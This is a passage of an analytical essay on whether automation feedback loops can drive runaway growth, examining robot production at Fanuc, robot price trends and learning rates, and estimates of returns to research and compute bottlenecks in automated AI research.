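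One Fanuc factory shows how quickly such automation improves. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a sheet metal plant that has made cabinets for robot controllers since 2000. Fanuc calls the plant its first attempt at full automation, although it had opened an "unmanned" robot factory 19 years earlier. At first, parts handling was inefficient and the equipment often stopped briefly. Fanuc changed the layout and added robot vision in a second building in 2011. A third building, opened in 2016, had 25 percent more capacity at a similar scale. Since 2022, the renewed first building has had 40 percent more capacity than the third.

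Together these gains come to 75 percent in 11 years, or about 5 percent a year. That is a respectable rate, though part of the gain came from adding cutting machines. Robots did the production work, but most of the other improvements came from engineers who studied the faults and bottlenecks of earlier buildings to make the next one better.

Fanuc also needs few robots to make robots. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, counted more than 2,700 in 20 Fanuc factories. Three years later, Bloomberg estimated that roughly half a million Fanuc robots were installed worldwide. The company was therefore using about half a percent as many robots as it had installed for customers. By comparison, about 7 percent of Brown and Sharpe's machine tools went to other toolmakers. Fanuc's demand comes almost entirely from other industries, whereas in the imaginary loop of self-copying machines, demand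 comes from the machines' own expansion.

### Robots became cheaper, then the decline slowed

The price of a robot halved between 1990 and 2005, according to SNS's research brief *Robots at work*, and fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level after adjustment for better quality. These declines work out at 4.5 and 10 percent a year. The brief covers a study of the same name, Graetz and Michaels (2018), which estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to yearly growth in labor productivity in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007.

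Quality-adjusted robot prices in Japan fell fastest in the 1990s, more slowly in the 2000s, and hardly at all from 2010 to 2018, according to the Bank of Japan index used in *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021). If superautomation had taken hold, the decline should have sped up as robot makers automated more of their own work.

They then divided average selling prices by this index to estimate how much better the robots themselves had become. For example, if the average price stays the same while the price of a robot of constant quality falls by 5 percent, the average robot is about 5 percent better. By this measure, annual quality growth was about 3 percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. *Measuring robot quality*, a shorter account by Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, suggests that ideas for better robots may be getting harder to find. It also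 warns that the method misses software that lets robots do new kinds of work, so the real slowdown may have been milder.

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) analyzed Japanese robot sales from 1978 to 2017 and found that welding robots became steadily cheaper, but the price of assembly robots fell less. Superautomation relies heavily on assembly robots because robot makers need them to put robots together.

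Much of the decline also had causes that don't require robots to build robots, such as cheap microprocessors and new competitors. *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (Kodaira, 2024) attributes the progress of the 1980s to better electric motors and mechanical parts, and that of the 1990s to microprocessors and information processing. Customers demanded much lower prices in the 1990s, which drove some robot makers out of the market. In Robohub's *Prices of industrial robots are going down* (2014), the robotics professor Ilian Bonev expected Chinese manufacturers and small startups to force prices down further. He had just seen a $15,000 arm made in China that resembled a well-known Danish model.

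Average revenue per robot fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Interact Analysis cited by The Robot Report. The world's stock of working robots grew by more than 80 percent over those years, judging by the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). If the stock is used as a proxy for cumulative output, the apparent learning rate is about 20 percent, the same as in the earlier examples. But Interact Analysis says that fierce competition squeezed manufacturers' margins, so the cost of making a robot probably fell less than its price. The revenue figures are also not adjusted for inflation or changes in quality.

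### How strong the loop is

Lower prices help superautomation only if customers respond by buying enough extra robots. Adachi and colleagues found that when the robot price an industry faced fell by 1 percent, the industry used about 1.54 percent more robots.

Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives a rough estimate of its strength. With a learning rate of 20 percent, b is 0.32, so 1 percent more robots lowers the price by 0.32 percent. Customers then use 0.32 × 1.54, or about 0.5 percent, more robots. Each further round adds about half as much as the one before, so the total increase levels off at roughly twice the original.

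| Learning rate | Strength of the loop | Final effect of 1% more robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 0.79 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.54 | grows without limit |

The loop would sustain itself only at a learning rate above about 36 percent. The calculation assumes that customers worldwide resemble those in one country and that output alone causes the fall in price. If output caused only half of the fall, as in the wartime data, the loop's strength at a 20 percent learning rate would be about 0.25.

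One investment firm, ARK Invest, did expect a loop in the bottom row. Its *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* used Wright's law with a learning rate of 50 percent. It predicted that by 2025 robots would cost less than $11,000 and annual sales would reach 3.4 million, up from roughly 380,000 in 2017. A little over 600,000 robots were installed in 2025. The average price in 2024 was close to the $24,000 that the Boston Consulting Group had expected for 2025, a figure ARK had dismissed as far too conservative.

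### More robots without a takeoff

The number of robots has still grown quickly, and much faster than in the 2000s, but growth is no longer accelerating. The world stock rose by 4 percent a year from 2004 to 2009, according to federation figures in *Automation and productivity*. It more than doubled in the seven years to 2025, which requires average growth of at least 10 percent a year. In 2025 it grew by 9 percent, to 5 million. The federation expects yearly installations to rise by 9 percent in 2026 and then by about 7 percent a year, to 806,000 in 2029.

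China accounted for nearly all the recent increase. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before. The rest of the world installed roughly 250,000 in each year. The federation's president credited China's national robotics strategy, and the federation expects labor shortages to keep demand growing there.

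Japan is the clearest evidence that falling robot prices do not always lead to more robots. Its robot stock per worker rose sharply in the 1980s, then leveled off or fell from the 1990s onward, even though prices kept falling. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to old robots wearing out, a shrinking manufacturing sector and weak overall investment. Their estimate of 1.54 is compatible with the decline because it compares industries in the same years, which excludes slumps that affect all of them. In 2025, 44 years after Fanuc's first robot-building plant opened, robot installations in Japan fell by 19 percent.

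The world market has at times behaved similarly. Drives & Controls' *More than 500,000 robots shipped in 2023 as prices fell* reports, citing Interact Analysis, that shipments stayed level that year despite lower prices. In 2024, Interact Analysis recorded falls in both shipments and prices.

South Korea has more robots per manufacturing employee than any other country, with 1,066 for every 10,000 employees compared with a world average of 152 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Yet its yearly installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. If robots made further automation steadily easier, those installations should be rising.

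Demand also depends on a few industries. Makers of electrical machinery and vehicles accounted for 68 percent of Japanese robot purchases in 2017. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery made up 72 percent of Chinese installations in 2025. These industries make large numbers of similar products, which suits robots that repeat the same movements. Once they have automated this work, manufacturers of cheaper robots need customers whose work varies more.

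### The cost of everything except the robot

A new robot arm can do nothing useful in a factory until engineers choose or design a gripper, build fixtures that hold the parts, install sensors and safety barriers, and write and test the program. This work is called integration. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that most robotic assembly processes suited only one product and that engineers had to develop and debug each one separately.

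Adachi and colleagues observed only the price of a robot's main parts, such as the arm, and had to assume that integration, the work of fitting the robot to a job, became cheaper at a similar pace. If a robot costs $25,000 and integration costs $50,000, halving the price of the robot lowers the customer's bill by only 17 percent. Even a free robot would lower it by only a third. Using robots to build robots would save money on the arm, so most of the customer's cost would remain.

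There is a similar limit inside the robot factory. Fanuc's 80 percent covers only assembly, so it can't be compared directly with the threshold for runaway growth, which was about 68 percent of all inputs by cost at a 20 percent learning rate. If assembly makes up a tenth of the cost of a robot, robots doing 80 percent of the assembly would supply 8 percent of the inputs, and automating the rest of the assembly would save at most another 2 percent of the cost.

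Fanuc's robots also help with machining, casting and painting, so their real share is larger. But Fanuc lists no steel or computer chip plants among its factories. A robot maker has to buy such inputs, and better assembly robots do little to make them cheaper.

People have also remained important in the industries that use robots. Adachi and colleagues found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices raised employment in those industries by 0.44 percent, because lower costs let companies expand production.

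AI may reduce the cost of integration. The federation reports that easier programming is already making robots cheaper to deploy, and that AI and machine vision let them do more kinds of work. A robot that could learn a new job from a few demonstrations would need much less custom engineering, and small workshops could afford one. That would strengthen the link between cheaper robots and higher demand, though the improvement would come from AI research rather than from robots building robots.

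### Humanoids

Humanoid robots could avoid some of the integration cost because factories already suit the human body. Their prices have fallen much faster than those of ordinary robot arms. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025.

Selling prices don't show who or what built the robots, so a drop of more than 70 percent in the average price over two years isn't enough to establish that superautomation has begun. An average can also fall because a company starts selling smaller or simpler models or accepts lower profits. Prices across the industry still ranged from around $16,000 to more than $250,000.

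There is clearer direct evidence of ordinary robot arms building robots than of humanoids doing so. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) include a photograph of robots from the Japanese company Yaskawa assembling other robots, and pictures of humanoids from Neura Robotics working in car assembly. The photographs show that robots can do these jobs, but not how much human labor they save. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to direct AI research toward physical uses such as robots. A better test than photographs or plans would be the hours of human work that go into each humanoid. If a feedback loop in production were strengthening, those hours would fall faster as humanoids took over more of the work, even in a factory that kept making the same model.

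## How fast returns diminish in AI research

For AI software, the most important figure is β, which measures how much more research each improvement takes than the last. Historically, β has been about 0.2 for chips and far higher for the wider economy. The published version of Bloom and colleagues' study gives a β of 3.1 for the productivity of the US economy, a little below the 3.4 in their earlier draft. At 3.1, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last.

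If λ is 1, these values correspond to returns to research (r) of about 5 for chips, which is above the runaway threshold of 1, and about 0.3 for the economy, which is below it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual way to estimate r is the one already applied to chips. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the research equation gives

r = λ / β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

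Both rates are continuous, so a quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula to AI. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research input combines researchers and experimental compute, each weighted by its share of research spending. Outsiders don't know those shares, but both inputs roughly triple each year, so the weights make no difference. The result is

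r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This is exactly the threshold. The calculation excludes the computing power companies spend on AI research assistants, because they publish almost no data on it.

### Chess programs and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used unusually detailed data on Stockfish, a free chess program. They used the chess ratings of successive versions to work out how much less computation each one needed to play equally well. They measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran each day on a shared platform.

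From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the research equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, taking account of when testing rose and fell, gives an r of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division works only when growth is steady, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The choice of method moved the estimate from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

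The fitted estimate has its own weakness, because developers may run more tests when they already expect progress.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They combined each rate with broad starting assumptions about r and used the number of people publishing in the field as the research input. The last column of the table shows 1/r, which is comparable with Bloom and colleagues' β for chips and the economy.

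| Software | Growth in efficiency | r | 90 percent range for r | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | doubles every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 0.6 |
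| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all be true) | doubles every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 0.3 |

By these central estimates, returns diminish faster in AI software than in chips, but more slowly than in the wider economy. Each doubling in computer vision takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, compared with 1.15 times for chips. Only SAT solvers come close to chips, and that result has the weakest basis. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual pace of Moore's law with a remark in another study that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

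The economy's β is also less certain than it looks. Research and productivity rose together so closely that, for telling λ and β apart, 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity, and experience curves have the same problem.

### From software in general to language models

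Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from these results and gives the most weight to computer vision. It then adjusts r upward for two kinds of progress missing from the data. One is improvement after a model's main training, such as through better prompts or software that lets the model use tools. The other is new abilities, which efficiency measures can't fully capture. Eth and Davidson think each could raise r by up to a factor of two.

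Their best guess is that r lies between about 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed, because researchers could then run fewer experiments than if it grew. Both ranges include 1, and the adjustments are based on judgment rather than measurement.

Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which gives an r of 4. They advise particular caution about this figure. Most programmers and graduates were not trying to improve those algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of the research that did.

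Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimates were all above 1, and the highest was for language models. But the uncertainty was large, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, notes that the estimated ranges include values both above and below 1.

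They then tried a measure based on OpenAI. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold, and its spending on computing at about 1.3, or 3.7-fold. If computing made up two thirds of research costs and efficiency tripled each year,

r = 1.10 / (1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1.3) ≈ 0.96

If staff were the only research input, r would be about 1.3, so the choice of whether to count computing power is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

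### Why a return near one settles little

Small errors in estimating the growth of research input have the same effect. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, r is 1.2 if research input grows 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, and 0.88 if it grows 3.5-fold. The available estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from doubling to tripling each year, so they aren't precise enough to show whether the loop would run away or gradually slow.

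The difference matters a great deal in theory. The table shows an example in which AI has just taken over all software research and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year | Total gain from those doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 | 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 | 32-fold |
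| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 8 | 256-fold |
| 1.0 | same | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times | 20 | about a million-fold |

With r at 1.1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 16 months. The large gains depend on having no delays for training or experiments, so they are not forecasts. But the table also shows that progress can be fast at first even when r is below the threshold. Forethought compares the 32-fold gain at r = 0.7 with the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems, which also includes gains from more and better chips.

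Estimates of r don't show how long r will stay at that level, because it falls as a technology nears its limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the first AI systems that can do all AI research will be close to the limit of what software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips, but nobody has measured how far away that limit is.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The estimates above mostly assume that the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three figures that roughly agree with this pace: Epoch AI's estimate that the requirement halves every eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold progress a year, and an estimate of threefold progress a year based on the prices of freely downloadable models.

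Other estimates vary much more widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year in experiments that kept the training data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes improvements made after a model's main training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold per year. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least training computation. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of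 its training computation. The small model looks extremely efficient if the calculation leaves out the computation used to train the large one.

The next table shows what these estimates would imply for r, depending on how fast research input grows.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input doubles yearly | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
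| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, highest value | 60-fold | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

If the tenfold figure for progress is right, r is above 1 for any plausible growth in research input. The tenfold figure would also reverse Cunningham and colleagues' tentative finding that the feedback loop in AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration. They multiply r by two other elasticities, for the effect of better algorithms on capability and of capability on research. The product is about 0.6 when r is 1, and rises to about 1.2 when r is 2.1 and the other figures are unchanged. But 1.2 probably overstates the strength of the loop, because one of the other figures relies on researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very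 likely too high.

Calculating the larger values of r also requires data on research input from the same years. Input may have grown faster recently, as efficiency may have. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's publications, spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI as of November 2026. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. These figures include computing used to serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to research input.

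### Efficiency as a remainder

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much AI has improved, estimate how much of the gain came from more computing power, and attribute the rest to algorithms. For example, if a new model used four times as much training computation as an old one, but matching it with the old methods would have taken 12 times as much as the old one used, the remaining factor of three counts as algorithmic progress. Economists calculate total factor productivity in the same way, and in both cases any mistake about the other inputs becomes an error in the estimate.

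Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, so estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient are likely to contain mistakes. One common method fits a trend line to the few models that each reached a given level of capability with less computation than any before. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were released about a month apart and performed similarly. GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training computation, and if that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

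Other methods rely on a statistical model of the whole field. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, admits that one of his studies assumed all companies were equally good at software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

A simpler comparison suggests rapid progress. The open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of computation to train. Epoch AI uses this comparison to estimate that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

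Better data may explain much of the gain. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose basic designs are fairly similar. Over that period, developers moved from raw web text to carefully filtered and synthetic data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

If outside suppliers produced much of the improvement, counting only laboratory staff leaves out many of the people responsible, and the estimate of r is probably too high. The loop could still be strong if AI can take over the suppliers' work, but it would be weaker if the gains depended on growing computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain at small scale, out of an estimated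 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

### Who counts as a researcher

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort even within one company, because it includes salespeople and lawyers and counts a new engineer the same as a leading scientist. It also excludes outside researchers whose ideas the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. For example, if half of the effective research came from laboratories whose staff tripled each year and half from universities where it grew by 20 percent, the average growth rate would be about 0.64 in log terms. If efficiency also tripled each year, r would rise from 1 to 1.7.

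The threshold of r = 1 assumes that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. That depends on how efficiently models run, but most estimates of r measure how efficiently they are trained. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that nobody knows whether returns are similar for both.

Tadepalli tries to measure running efficiency more directly. He first uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to infer how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. The continuous rate is 1.17 a year, or about 3.2-fold. Because this comes from only a few models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 0.92, or 2.5-fold. Staff at leading companies grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 to 0.88 a year, so r is between 1.05 and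 1.08. This is the newest estimate, but r exceeds the threshold by much less than the likely error in either growth rate.

### An experience curve for AI models

Researchers have apparently not yet fitted the cost of AI models to their cumulative output, so there is no learning rate to compare with the 20 percent typical of airplanes. Studies of AI costs instead track how they change over time. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost of getting a correct answer from the cheapest suitable model. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months for one set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, and every 7.1 months for a harder set, AIME 2024. For simpler tasks, the cost typically fell sharply at first and then leveled off.

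Turning these figures into a learning rate requires data on output. If the total number of answers AI models had ever produced grew tenfold a year, the apparent learning rate would be about 62 percent for MATH-500 and 30 percent for AIME 2024, even though both figures come from the same industry over the same nine months. It is also doubtful that growing output explains either decline, since developers were improving their models throughout.

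It is also unclear what one unit of AI output should be. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, while the cost of running the most capable models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Larger models and more reasoning per answer have offset the falling price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An experience curve for tokens would therefore slope downward, while one for answers from the best available model might slope upward.

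The closest existing curves describe how a single model's performance improves as it processes more training data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares an engineer who plans a large training run to one using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft. The shapes are similar, but a training curve doesn't show how much cheaper the next model will be to develop, or how much research that will take.

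## Which bottlenecks remain when AI does the research

Estimates of r come from years in which AI companies added staff and chips together. If AI took over the research, the supply of researchers could jump while other inputs grew at their usual pace, and the scarcest of those inputs would limit progress. Machine tools, chips and robots all ran into similar limits. The table lists the bottlenecks in those industries and their possible counterparts in AI research.

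| Limit | In earlier industries | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labor | Payroll took 58 percent of toolmakers' value added, and engineers had to fit each robot to its job | People who choose research goals, review results and approve releases |
| Factories and equipment | New chips needed new printing machines and plants that took years to build | Chips for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers |
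| Money | Machine tool sales collapsed in slumps, and the cost of a chip plant doubled about every four years | Revenue, and investors' willingness to pay for data centers |
| Demand | Customers needed fewer machine tools as the tools got faster | Customers' uses for AI, and the problems and data those uses provide |

### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Developers test ideas mostly by training models with them, usually much smaller models than they plan to release. Extra researchers can't run these tests without chips, but they can choose experiments more carefully and stop hopeless ones early. How far researchers can replace computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which also drives the weak-link model.

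Suppose that researchers and experimental compute count equally, and a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, its research effort is multiplied by

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.8

The table gives the results for other values and for larger increases.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | unlimited |
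| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| close to 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

With ten times the researchers, a σ of 0.83 gives much the same result as a σ of 1. The early results of automation might therefore provide little evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

The top and bottom rows are the two estimates of σ that Whitfill and Wu (2025) got from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The data cover staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model counts all the computing power used for research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted their spending toward it so strongly that σ comes out at 2.58.

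Their second model counts only experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages fell as a share of spending. Staff apparently could not replace the experiments, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both figures are uncertain. They come from only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio has little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices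 differently, σ in the first model fell to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit, in this case roughly 300 times the original level.

In their theory, a σ below 1 rules out runaway software progress on fixed chips unless ideas get easier to find as the technology advances, which they consider implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

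Even a σ of exactly 1 would be a serious obstacle. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that computing power makes up about two thirds of research costs. Doubling only the researchers then counts as a third of a doubling of research input, so r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year implies an r of 2.1 if research input triples, which is above 1 but below 3.

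Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the premise that the number of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers and experiments would then double together, which doubles research effort whatever the value of σ.

Forethought points out that the world can run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, even if skeptics are right that only experiments near that size count and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number.

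Many improvements also needed few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to the main stage of training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more computation than training GPT-2 took. However, the computing requirements of the more demanding improvements doubled every year, and the count weights small adjustments and breakthroughs equally.

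Studies that provide better evidence would not be hard to design. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

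The gains from new algorithms are very uneven. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale tests had explained less than a tenfold gain, so they trained models of different sizes to find the source of the rest. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of neural network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

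The switch to transformers cut the computation required by an estimated factor of about 350, based on extrapolation to the amount of computation typically used to train notable AI models in 2023. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and the other innovations counted contributed 2.6. These estimates multiply to about 3,360, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. The switch and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

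Part of the apparently steady stream of discoveries was therefore companies moving to larger scales, where the transformer saved them more and more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, that part would stop too. For training runs of a fixed, very small size, progress over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 2.1-fold a year for training budgets that grew as they actually did.

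Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for automated research. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training computation, and suppose that capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. AI researchers could produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. They might also fail to recognize these algorithms, because an algorithm that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

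A good reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also give, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

The factor of 350 is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A small error in the slope would change the result considerably. The study covers innovations only through 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress in training models to reason. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much firmer than the estimate of how large that advantage now is.

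### Where people hold up the work

Software development is an early example of AI taking over one stage of a longer process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

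| Measure of activity | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people, who still review the changes and manage the releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage. If the two had equal weight, even unlimited AI output would raise a single stage's output by only 26 percent.

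Releases vary in size, though. Pull requests rose much more than releases did, so each release may have contained about twice as many changes as before. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, including the code AI laboratories use in research. A laboratory can use a faster training program the day it is finished, without preparing it for customers.

AI research still has its own forms of review, because somebody has to decide which results to trust and which idea deserves a training run that will occupy most of the company's chips. AI may take over these decisions fairly soon. Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of research is shrinking, based on the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. On his scale, anything above 1 is fast enough to support runaway growth, and his central estimate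 is 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do on a given number of chips, was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of his simulations. If he is right, the supply of chips to run AI researchers will probably be a bigger bottleneck than human labor. But his estimate depends on a trend in well-defined tasks with measured completion times, and choosing a research direction is neither well defined nor easy to time.

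### Demand and the supply of problems

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or customers may have needed more time to find them.

An AI company can use its own research, so weak demand for apps wouldn't stop the feedback loop directly. But weak demand could still leave researchers with too few problems to learn from. Toolmakers improved their machines by solving problems for makers of rifles, sewing machines and bicycles, and *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI developers depend on customers in a similar way.

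For most jobs, Reed writes, the internet describes the work but has no record of anyone doing it. More efficient learning would not make up for the missing data. Software is an exception because the internet contains the code itself. A laboratory cut off from customers would have to invent its own tests, and its models could get better at the tests without getting better at the job. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test.

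This is a strong argument against expecting automated research to produce an AI that quickly excels at everything. It is weaker against a feedback loop confined to AI research, because developers can measure some results, such as the computation needed to train a model, without customers. But a company whose AI improved only at research would have little new to sell, and it would still need money for chips.

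### Paying for more chips

In the financial loop, better AI attracts more paying customers, and the added revenue buys more chips, which are used to make the AI better still. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of this loop adds to that of the software loop. They roughly estimate the software loop's strength at about 0.6, so the financial loop would have to contribute more than 0.4 for growth to accelerate. Suppose that 1 percent more computing power improves a company's models enough to raise its revenue by 0.5 percent. If the company keeps spending the same share of revenue on chips, and chip prices don't rise, the financial loop contributes 0.5 and the total is 1.1. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much additional computing power raises revenue.

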